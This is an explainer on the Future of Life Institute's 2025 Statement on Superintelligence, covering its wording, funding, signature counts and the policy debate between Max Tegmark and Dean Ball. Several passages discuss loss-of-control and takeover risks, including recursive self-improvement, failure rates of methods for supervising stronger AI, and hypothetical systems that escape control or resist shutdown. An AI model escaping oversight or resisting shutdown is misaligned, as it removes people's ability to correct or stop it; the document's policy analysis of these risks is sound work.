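# The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence: its call for a ban and the AI company leaders who did not sign

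## The statement and the letters that came before it

The Statement on Superintelligence is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform every human at essentially every mental task, and sets two conditions for lifting the ban. Several hundred people had signed when the first news reports appeared, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. No chief executive of a leading US AI developer signed.

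### The text and its preamble

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence of 30 words. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. One is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in". It gives no end date for the ban, and FLI did not specify who would impose it or how anyone would decide whether a given system fell under it.

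In a short preamble, FLI grants that AI tools may bring great gains in health and prosperity, then writes that many AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade. It lists the concerns this raises, which are people becoming economically obsolete and powerless, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, and possible human extinction. The preamble ends by saying that the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In philosophy and game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. By that reasoning, the list of signatories matters at least as much as the statement itself, because it shows scientists who worry in private that many colleagues worry too.

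FLI was referring to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By mid-2025 both Meta and OpenAI had named superintelligence as a goal. Meta even named its language-model division after it, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). His remark was a forecast rather than a commitment to build it, but it fits the ten-year horizon in the preamble. The preamble's claim about "many leading AI companies" is looser, since AFP described most major developers as striving for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match human intellectual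 abilities, with superintelligence as a further ambition.

### Who FLI is and who pays for it

FLI dates from 2014 and works on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and AI researcher, chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder, runs it. A third co-founder, Jaan Tallinn, co-created Skype and was an early investor in DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of doomerism that would slow innovation and hand the AI race to China, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

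Most of FLI's wealth appears to come from one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile of the group, puts the gift at $665.8 million. FLI eventually turned the tokens into about $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, and Buterin says he had expected it to sell no more than $10 to 25 million worth. He no longer considers himself a close ally. He objects that FLI moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI, which is a fair description of work like the statement.

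FLI's ordinary income is tiny by comparison. It reported $624,714 for 2023, of which one individual gave $600,000. According to InfluenceWatch, Buterin's money covered the rest of that year's costs, and most of his gift was set aside as an endowment. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* reports more than 1,800 donations since the institute's founding and says that it takes none from Big Tech. But Elon Musk, who now has his own frontier lab, xAI, paid for FLI's first programme of AI safety research grants shortly after 2014.

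### Three earlier documents

FLI's 2017 Asilomar principles, quoted in the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, already included a rule that work on superintelligence must serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit everyone, not a single state or organisation. Like the 2025 statement, the rule set conditions on superintelligence, but it presupposed that somebody would develop it and left the developers to judge whether they met those conditions.

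The institute became widely known with its next letter, the "pause letter" of March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and the letter called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), and Musk went on to found a competing AI company, xAI. Altman did not sign. He objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023).

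Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a separate nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. In it, CAIS urged the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed this one, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and its president Daniela Amodei, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Musk and Wozniak had not signed either, at least on the first day.

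Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told reporters that the extinction statement was short because the main message gets lost in a long text and people "might object to small details". He hoped it would prompt others to think about policy. Meyer gave a less generous explanation for why the executives signed, writing that the sentence made their technology sound powerful and contained no concrete action that could limit what they did later. Both explanations can be true, and what the labs did next is consistent with either. The statement did not mention training, so a signer could train a bigger model without breaking it.

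The 2023 statement did put the heads of three frontier labs on record, though. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the October 2025 statement, on a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Russell can attribute that view to the developers in good part because of the 2023 signatures.

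FLI's 2025 text follows the form of the CAIS statement and makes the same kind of demand as the pause letter. In its 2023 preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, CAIS introduced a "succinct statement below" and hoped to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took the most severe risks seriously. FLI used the same phrases in 2025, but wrote that the experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The 2025 text also asked for considerably more than the CAIS statement.

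Like FLI's earlier pause letter, its 2025 statement demands that companies stop doing something, but the two differ in what companies must stop and for how long. The pause letter covered the next generation of models and would have expired after six months unless renewed. The 2025 prohibition applies to a kind of system that did not yet exist, and it has no expiry date. For a lab training a model in October 2025, the earlier demand would have disrupted work sooner, but the prohibition would stop the lab from pursuing its stated goal.

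During the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, a month before the statement, AI researchers and people working in the industry also called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. AFP described FLI's statement as echoing that call.

### The launch

FLI released the statement on 22 October together with a national US poll on attitudes to superintelligence and a press release with many quotations from signers. FLI's website dates the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), to 27 March 2026, but the text was written for the launch. It announces that the institute launched the initiative "today", and AFP's report of 22 October 2025 contains, word for word, its long quotation from Aguirre about AI corporations racing toward smarter-than-human machines. The later date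 probably records a republication.

FLI listed the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post among the outlets that covered the statement. Reporters differed over what people had signed. AFP wrote of an "end" to the development of AI that could outsmart humans, Ammon News of a "pause", and Semafor of a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. SiliconANGLE said the signers wanted to suspend work on AGI, which is a lower threshold than the one in the preamble.

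### How many people signed

The number of signatures rose so fast on the first day, 22 October, that reports from that date differ by a factor of twenty. AFP reported more than 700 and Ammon News over 850. Later that day The National (2025) reported more than 1,500, and by evening FLI was advertising over 15,000 on social media. Presumably FLI had approached the first several hundred signatories in advance, and the public signed once the news was out.

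Some days after the launch, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the number of signatures at 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) monthly newsletter from about the end of October, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave "almost 65,000" in its text, slightly fewer than in its headline. A Center for AI Safety newsletter from roughly the same time gave more than 50,000, very likely from an earlier reading of the counter. FLI's next newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), reported more than 120,000 "in just over one month", which means by late November.

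Later figures don't match each other. The latest count with a firm date is from 26 July 2026, when the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, a group that campaigns through online petitions. But the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters shows the number 134,015 between two entries, below the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 and above the Statement on Superintelligence.

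The number belongs to the statement. An earlier version of the list by the Future of Life Institute, from before the declaration went up, already has 134,015 directly above the statement's title. It also follows naturally from the 120,000 of late November. Since the figure is identical in both versions, the list evidently holds a stored total from the winter of 2025–26 and does not update. (The same list dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before anyone outside could have read about it, so its details need some care.)

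FLI has not explained the remaining gap of 62,625 signatures. It may have removed names. On the evening of the launch, forum user plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that people could sign either on the main site or through Ekō, and guessed that Ekō checked its signers less and that its names were included in the total. If the winter figure included many Ekō signatures, a later decision to count only 5,000 of them would produce a drop like this. FLI says that it filters all published signatures for spam and duplicates and that a staff member reviews them.

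The July page may instead have displayed an old number. A total of 71,390 fits the first days of November 2025, shortly after the count of almost 65,000 and well before the 120,000. If the counter stuck then, there need not have been a mass deletion. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The conservative figure is 71,390, and the highest total FLI has displayed is 134,015.

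## What "superintelligence" and "prohibition" mean in the statement

FLI's 30-word text does not define "superintelligence" or "prohibition". The preamble, the press release and the organisers' remarks to reporters each explain "superintelligence" in different words. FLI did not define "prohibition" anywhere, and most of the dispute after the launch was about what carrying one out would involve.

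### FLI's definitions

In the preamble, FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release defines it less strictly, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The organisers described it to TIME as a system that can surpass human performance on all useful tasks, and they believed it could arrive in as little as one to two years.

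| Where FLI gave the definition | Compared with | Margin | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | all humans | significant | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Press release | all humans | any | most cognitive tasks |
| Remarks to TIME | human performance | any | all useful tasks |

"Most" and "essentially all" differ greatly in practice because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. A system that beat every human at two thirds of all cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence under the press release's wording but fall well short under the preamble's. TIME's wording omits "cognitive". Taken literally, it would include physical work such as plumbing, so a system without a robot body could never qualify. FLI probably did not intend these differences, since a press officer and a reporter were each summarizing the same idea, but a law would have to resolve them.

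Some reporters described a higher threshold than the statement does. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, wrote of a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. The preamble's "all humans" more naturally means each human taken singly. A system might outperform every individual and still fall short of everybody working together, since a large company or a scientific field can do things that no single person can. In the press release, Bengio used a lower threshold than the preamble, warning of systems that could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years.

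The preamble's definition is the best one to use because it appeared on the same page as the text that people signed. At about the time of the statement, Tegmark, Bengio and others also published a paper that defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and divides intelligence into ten domains. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, GPT-4 scored 27% on the paper's scale and GPT-5 an estimated 57%. The scale is useful for AGI, but it cannot show when a system has surpassed every human because its standard is one well-educated adult.

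### Hard cases

Dean Ball pressed hardest on the definition. He had been the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House for a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. He debated the statement with Tegmark on a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, released on 21 November 2025 as Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* contains a full transcript.

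A model that beats every mathematician but cannot run a business is not a superintelligence by the preamble's wording, nor by TIME's, since running a business is a useful task. "Most cognitive tasks" is harder to apply because there is no official list of cognitive tasks, and the share the model has mastered depends on whether mathematics counts as one task or many.

Ball posed a harder case, a future "GPT-7" that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, has compressed a century of progress in several sciences into a decade or less, and is better at law and programming than anybody alive. He expected something like it by roughly 2030, did not think it inherently dangerous, and asked how one could deny that it was superintelligent. Under the press release's wording, it probably would be. The preamble would not cover it as long as good human managers, negotiators and politicians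 were still better at their own work. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher who signed, read the preamble this way, writing that the systems in question are not limited to maths and coding and can also outthink people in persuasion, hacking and politics.

Ball worried about how legislators would define superintelligence. A ban needs a legal definition, and he thought any workable one would also cover systems that most people would want. He predicted that, in practice, the authorities would ban models by generation. GPT-5 was the current model at the time, and he expected them to allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 because somebody had decided it was too scary.

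An AI that automates AI research is a more awkward case for the statement's supporters. A lab could build such a system without crossing the preamble's line, because being better than people at one kind of scientific work is far from being better at essentially all cognitive tasks. But if the system designs a better successor, and that successor designs a better one still, superintelligence could follow without much further human effort. The mathematician Irving J. Good described this loop in the 1960s. Tegmark argued that the older idea of superintelligence always included being better than people at AI research. He compared automating that research to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it, and which requires special laboratories and prior approval.

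Ball replied that every general-purpose technology improves itself. People used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and none of these loops ran out of control. Tegmark answered that people had always been in those loops to slow them down, and that a nuclear explosion shows how fast a chain reaction goes without them. His answer was stronger, since loops with people in them are weak evidence about loops without people. It is a reason to have defined superintelligence differently, but it does not bring the research system under the preamble's definition. At least one signer, Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, seems to have thought the statement already covered such systems. He explained that he signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, "especially via recursive self-improvement".

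The prohibition is hard to apply to a training run whose result nobody can predict, because it covers development, which happens before there is a system to test. If it applies only to systems that turn out to be superintelligent, it comes too late. Applying it to every run that might produce one would require someone to decide how high the probability must be before a run is prohibited.

In the spring of 2024, Ball opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI models, partly because he saw no clear reason why more training on internet text would produce dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Around the time the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ball had said in advance that he would change his mind if a model demonstrably reasoned this way and performed as he expected. The results in biology and hacking were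 so much better that he did change his mind about the risk, and a year later he supported a narrower bill, SB 53. A regulator could also name abilities in advance and watch for them, but it would see them only after a lab had trained the model.

### What FLI left open

FLI named no enforcer or trigger, and it left unclear whether labs could continue research that stops short of superintelligence. "Development" could mean building the finished system or all the work that leads up to it. Semafor read it broadly, as did one signer, who wrote in Asia Times that he and hundreds of others had called "for superintelligence research to stop". Almost any advance in general-purpose AI could lead to superintelligence, so a prohibition read this way would come close to shutting down the frontier labs' research. FLI's press release suggests the narrower reading. According to Hardin, the signers were not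 calling for slower AI development and wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education.

The organisers deliberately kept the text vague. They told TIME that a minimal text would attract a broad range of signers, and Aguirre said that meaningful change would still need regulation. In the debate, Tegmark argued that the vagueness was useful because broad agreement comes first and creates the political will for experts to work out legal language. Senator Bernie Sanders later attempted to write such language in a bill.

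Others have offered more detailed plans. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A date is easier to check than a scientific consensus, but it still requires a definition of which systems have to wait.

### Two narrow readings

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the press release and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, however, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it".

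They were probably describing the same rule. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and hardly anyone calls that a ban on drugs. If superintelligence is treated the same way, the statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as is usual for dangerous products. Russell's description fits the condition about scientific consensus well, but it fits public buy-in less well, because the public could still refuse after a developer had met every safety requirement. A drug company also has a procedure to follow and eventually gets a decision from an agency, while FLI's text provides for neither.

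Mowshowitz, who signed, read the statement even more narrowly. He took it to mean roughly that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, at least under anything like present conditions. A proximate cause is the last significant step before the result, so the work of earlier years would be legal. He did not consider the statement a call to pause, or to stop building ordinary AI systems. He added that the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

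This deals with the research question better than anything FLI wrote. It is less helpful with the unpredictable training run, because the developers may not know which step is the last one. Mowshowitz also used two different thresholds, "might plausibly be a superintelligence" in one sentence and a "substantial chance" in another, and a one per cent risk might meet the first but not the second. How disruptive the ban would be also depends on whose forecast is right. If superintelligence was one to two years away, as the organisers told TIME, even the narrow version would have applied to the labs almost immediately.

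### Ball's objection

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, but in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent. He defined it as a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains, which is close to the preamble's definition. He doubted that such a system would be almost godlike, and he thought it unlikely to turn on people. His objection was mainly about who would end up in charge of it.

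Ball reasoned that without some kind of global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible, so the prohibition has to hold everywhere. But FLI wants it to hold only until superintelligence is safe, and Ball did not see how anyone could establish that without building superintelligence, or at least large parts of it. The global regime would therefore need what he called a "sanctioned venue and institution", the only place where the research was legal. A consortium of governments would run it. The Marketing AI Institute reported his point that governments already have armies, police and a monopoly on legitimate violence, and would then also have sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. He thought this was the worst possible way to build superintelligence, worse than the race between private labs, which he did not consider ideal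 either.

Much depends on the step about proof. Inspectors who stop other people from building a superintelligence do not thereby own one, and their power, though great, is of a familiar kind. The nearly unchecked power in Ball's argument comes from a body that forbids the research to everyone else and carries it out itself. (This is also why he said that he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban.)

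Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz objected that Krishnan was treating a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI, although Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI any time soon. The objection is fair, because if AGI is far off, a ban on something beyond it would affect almost nothing the labs are now doing, unless one takes "development" in the broad sense. In Mowshowitz's account, Krishnan did not argue for that sense.

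### Replies on enforcement and power

Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by arguing that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence. Mowshowitz was not convinced that ease of implementation mattered. For Ball's purposes it does, because a country that bans child labour protects its own children whatever its neighbours do, while a country that bans superintelligence gains little if a neighbour builds one. The comparison supports Tegmark's limited point that a demand can come before the definitions, but it does not help with enforcement.

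Tegmark's main argument about enforcement concerned China. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with powerful tools that it controls, from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a suicide race. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party cares a great deal about control and would never let a Chinese company overthrow it. If each government has its own reason to stop its own labs, a prohibition can hold in many countries without a world body to impose it. As evidence, Tegmark repeated Elon Musk's account of telling senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. Musk said that many of them looked unhappy. The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand and flatters Musk.

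The reasoning is sound, but it applies only if governments believe the system is uncontrollable. A lab that was confident it had solved the control problem, or a government that trusted such a lab, would have no reason to stop, and its rivals would know this. Ball thought that slowing down while others did not would be a very large disadvantage, and he doubted that the necessary cooperation would happen. Labenz, who had signed the statement, agreed that a real unilateral ban poses competitive risks that are hard to dismiss.

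Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, disputed that enforcement needs concentrated power. He argued that governments ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a central authority, and that it is possible to prove safety before building. He added that Ball's imagined regime was far from the best available trade-off between centralisation and safety. Mowshowitz agreed with the general direction but thought that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. In his view, regulators reduce the risk of most technologies to an acceptable level rather than requiring proof of safety.

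The debate's comparisons with biology only partly support Campos. American rules limit gain-of-function research without any world government, and Tegmark approved of them. But he also complained that a Wisconsin laboratory had been trying to make a very deadly strain of bird flu airborne. National rules like these can work without much centralisation and still allow the kind of accident that Tegmark thinks could happen only once with superintelligence.

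Tegmark's own alternative to a central institution was a regulator on the model of the FDA. The law need not define superintelligence at all, he said. It would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and companies would have to convince independent experts that their system would not cause them. Translation software would get through easily and the most powerful systems would face the most demanding tests. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against missing arms and legs would have been the wrong lesson, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. (He also claimed that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The true number is tiny, because the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, and that serves his argument better.)

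A regulator like this approves or refuses systems but does not build any, so it avoids the "sanctioned venue". Ball noticed how far this was from the statement. He called it a licensing regime and remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition itself. He was right that the proposal had changed, but it had changed less than it seemed, because Tegmark expected that no company could yet make a convincing safety case for superintelligence, and a licence that nobody can get has the same effect as a ban.

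Ball objected to licensing on practical grounds. He said that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check many specific claims about a plane's parts rather than asking manufacturers to prove it will never crash. There are no comparable claims yet for a general AI system. He also expected the regulator's role to grow. He would not worry about a panel that voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, because he thought a beneficial GPT-7 would pass unanimously. But a panel of unions and other interested groups that also considered jobs might block the same model. Tegmark conceded that this could become very political, and said he would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government.

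Their positions were quite close here. Ball said that if enough credible people supported such a test, the labs would probably run it without a law. He added that he would have reacted less strongly to a statement asking what guarantees the labs should be able to give. Labenz drew a conclusion from the same exchange that is unwelcome for his own side, which is that turning the statement into good policy will not be easy if a regulator like the FDA is the first model that comes to mind.

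### Whether a ban would be worse than the race

Even if Ball is right about the world body, his argument succeeds only if that body would be worse than the alternative. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked him why the regime he described would be worse than doing nothing. Alexander also defended statements of intent without a plan, because they let people discover that others care and then work on specific plans. Ball granted that the comparison with the abolition of slavery made sense, but he could not see how existing research would continue under the statement, and he thought Alexander had in mind a different policy from the one FLI's words suggest. Ball had also complained that any concrete version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", and Mowshowitz answered that building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible is not a nice policy to sign either.

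Ball based his ranking on what he told Shapira was his nightmare, a society in which a small group controls the decisive technology, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their lives. He thought licensing made this substantially more likely. Losing the race to China seemed bad to him but not the worst outcome, and he was not sure what losing would mean.

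Ball then had to weigh that future against the risk of extinction, on which he and Tegmark were very far apart. He put the chance of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though according to Labenz he later said he had made the figure up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies may legally release superintelligence without approval. He based this partly on a calculation with three MIT students, in which a popular method for supervising stronger AI systems failed 92% of the time under their most optimistic assumptions. Shapira concluded that their whole policy disagreement follows from these numbers. That is mostly true of the comparison with the present race, but less true of the worry about who would control a sanctioned project, since someone who thinks extinction quite likely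 could share that worry.

Ball's preference for learning by experience could mean that technical standards for AI arrive too late. He expected them to develop gradually, over the next decade or longer, with the courts dealing with harm in the meantime, though he had already conceded that lawsuits are no remedy for the most extreme risks. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might then arrive after superintelligence, Ball said they might. He also thought that labs would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released their drug either, if they had known.

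Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI. He told Axios on 18 June 2026 that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, confirmed the move the same day in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), giving a start date of 6 July. The Revolving Door Project's profile of him adds that the team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works on proposals for legislation and the company's internal governance. Ball made his case against the statement about eight months before the announcement, while he worked at a think tank, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's position.

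## The two conditions for lifting the ban

Under FLI's statement, the ban would end only when there is both public buy-in and a scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably." FLI set no threshold for either condition and did not say who would judge whether they were met, so critics and supporters had to guess how the ban would end.

### What would count as a consensus

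The phrase "scientific consensus" does not specify which scientists count. The Nobel laureates among the first signers include physicists and an economist, so FLI did not seek the views of AI researchers alone. It is harder to decide whether to count the staff of the frontier labs, who know the most advanced systems best but also have the most money at stake. In the Doom Debates discussion, Tegmark wanted independent scientists without a conflict of interest to judge, which rules out the companies' employees. Jon Wolfsthal, a signer who held a senior post at the National Security Council, wrote in Hardin's press release that nobody should unleash such a technology until "developers and their funders" know that it cannot escape human control. That would leave the decision with people Tegmark would exclude.

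The word "broad" is no clearer. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported a "broad consensus" on how AGI labs should manage risk. They had asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices, and a majority at least somewhat agreed with all but one. By that measure, 26 of the 51 could make a consensus, though support for many of the practices was far higher. A majority is good enough for deciding whether labs should let outsiders audit their models, since little goes wrong if the majority is mistaken. But hardly anybody would call a superintelligence safe if 26 experts thought it was and 25 expected it to kill everyone.

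FLI also put the burden of proof on those who want the ban lifted. The ban would end only when scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe, so a divided field keeps it in force. Tegmark said there is already a broad consensus that the control problem, keeping a much smarter system under human control, is unsolved, but the ban would stand even if that consensus gave way to open disagreement. It would probably stand for as long as Hinton and Bengio had doubts, because they are the most cited scientists in the field. A few prominent sceptics would therefore have something close to a veto. That is defensible when the risk is extinction, but the condition is much more demanding than it first appears.

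A consensus is also different from a proof. Engineers agree that airliners are safe, but none can prove that the next one won't crash. FLI's supporters and opponents blurred this difference almost at once. The press release described the 64% in FLI's poll as wanting "scientific agreement" that superintelligence is safe, FLI's own summary of the poll changed this to "proven safe", and Nolan wrote "provably safe". In the press release, Bengio asked for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a still stricter standard that no car or medicine could meet.

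The words "will be done" mean that scientists would have to agree that whoever builds superintelligence will in fact build it safely, which a method that works on paper doesn't establish. Race pressure might lead a lab to skip the slow parts of a method that everyone endorses, for fear that a rival would overtake it. So the consensus would have to cover the builder's conduct and circumstances as well as the engineering.

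### "Never" and "until proven safe"

Ball told Scott Alexander that he would have remained silent if FLI had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part of the consensus condition worried him, because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project and signed the statement. He imagined that FLI had added the clause as a concession to appeal to people like Ball, and concluded that FLI had guessed wrong. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange, agreed that most people would see the clause as a concession, and doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

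The complaint makes sense only alongside Ball's fear of a single sanctioned laboratory, which a permanent ban would not need. Otherwise it is odd, since a permanent ban would stop research at least as thoroughly as a temporary one. Kokotajlo was probably right about FLI's intention, but Ball had still found a real drawback in the clause. Ball also read the word "proven" into the clause, though the statement does not use it. Experiments on weaker systems could persuade scientists without amounting to a proof.

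On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The pause would end once a new federal body had set safety rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, thus set a condition for lifting the pause on less powerful systems but none for lifting the ban on superintelligence. Their condition is much easier to check than the consensus the Statement requires.

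Their ban may be less permanent than it sounds. Common Dreams described its target as programs that can surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. If the final bill requires both properties, the ban would not cover a superintelligence that people could reliably switch off. To apply that definition, somebody would again have to decide whether a lab had solved the problem of control.

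### How other fields decide that something is safe enough

Tegmark compared superintelligence to medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A drug company runs clinical trials to measure how often each side effect occurs and how much the drug helps. Experts with no financial stake in the outcome then weigh the harms against the benefits. For reactors, Tegmark said, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. (The US regulator treats that number as a goal rather than a legal limit.) In both procedures, a designated body decides based on specified evidence, without requiring proof that nothing will go wrong or waiting for the whole scientific community to agree.

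The reactor rule is closer to FLI's text because it requires permission before construction. The FDA lets a company make an unapproved drug and test it on volunteers under supervision, and the evidence comes from those trials. A prohibition on development, read broadly, would forbid the equivalent of the trials. This seriously weakens the comparison with drugs, which Tegmark used more than any other.

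The comparison with reactors is weak for a different reason, which is that nobody understands a system smarter than its inspectors the way engineers understand reactors. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they know how fission works and have long records of how pumps and valves fail. Tegmark and his students attempted a similar estimate for superintelligence, but it covers only one method of supervision and depends heavily on its assumptions. He asked people with better ideas to publish them so that others could examine them. A consensus would have to start with that kind of published work, and the risk estimates would have to fall very far before one formed.

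Ball objected that approval systems preserve the assumptions of the people who design them. The FDA judges drugs by their average results in large populations, he said, because its founders assumed that a disease was the same in every patient. But cancer differs between patients, and treatments designed for one person fit badly into the system. The first AI safety test that scientists agree on could become fixed in the same way. He also mentioned a company that released a genetically engineered mouth bacterium without consulting the FDA, because the law classed it as a probiotic.

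Some signers share his dislike of the model. Nathan Labenz, who believes patients should have a right to try unapproved medicines, said on Cognitive Revolution that he did not love the idea of an FDA for AI but might accept one if nothing better were available.

### FLI's poll

For evidence on public buy-in, FLI looked to the United States. Bryson Gillette, a communications and polling firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read, which defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to the definition in the statement's preamble.

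Respondents also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build such systems, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. This summary was balanced, but respondents also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and they read nothing about researchers who doubt this. When they then rated possible benefits and dangers, about two thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop the technology, and about as many called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it.

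The main question was how, if at all, companies should develop superhuman AI. Bryson Gillette sorted the answers into "not bought in" (64%), "ambiguous" (16%) and "bought in" (16%). Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds that only 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible". The remaining shares are approximate and calculated by subtraction.

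| View of superhuman AI | Share | Pollster's label |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | not bought in |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | about 34% | not bought in |
| Somewhere in between | 16% | ambiguous |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% | bought in |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | bought in |
| Not sure | about 4% | none |

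The 64% figure combines two positions. Roughly a third of Americans chose the one in FLI's statement, and almost as many wanted a permanent ban. FLI's summary makes this clear by adding "or should never be developed", but the press release and Nolan both left those words out. People who say "never" would presumably still prefer the statement to no ban, so 64% is a fair estimate of support for some kind of prohibition, but not of agreement with the conditions for lifting one.

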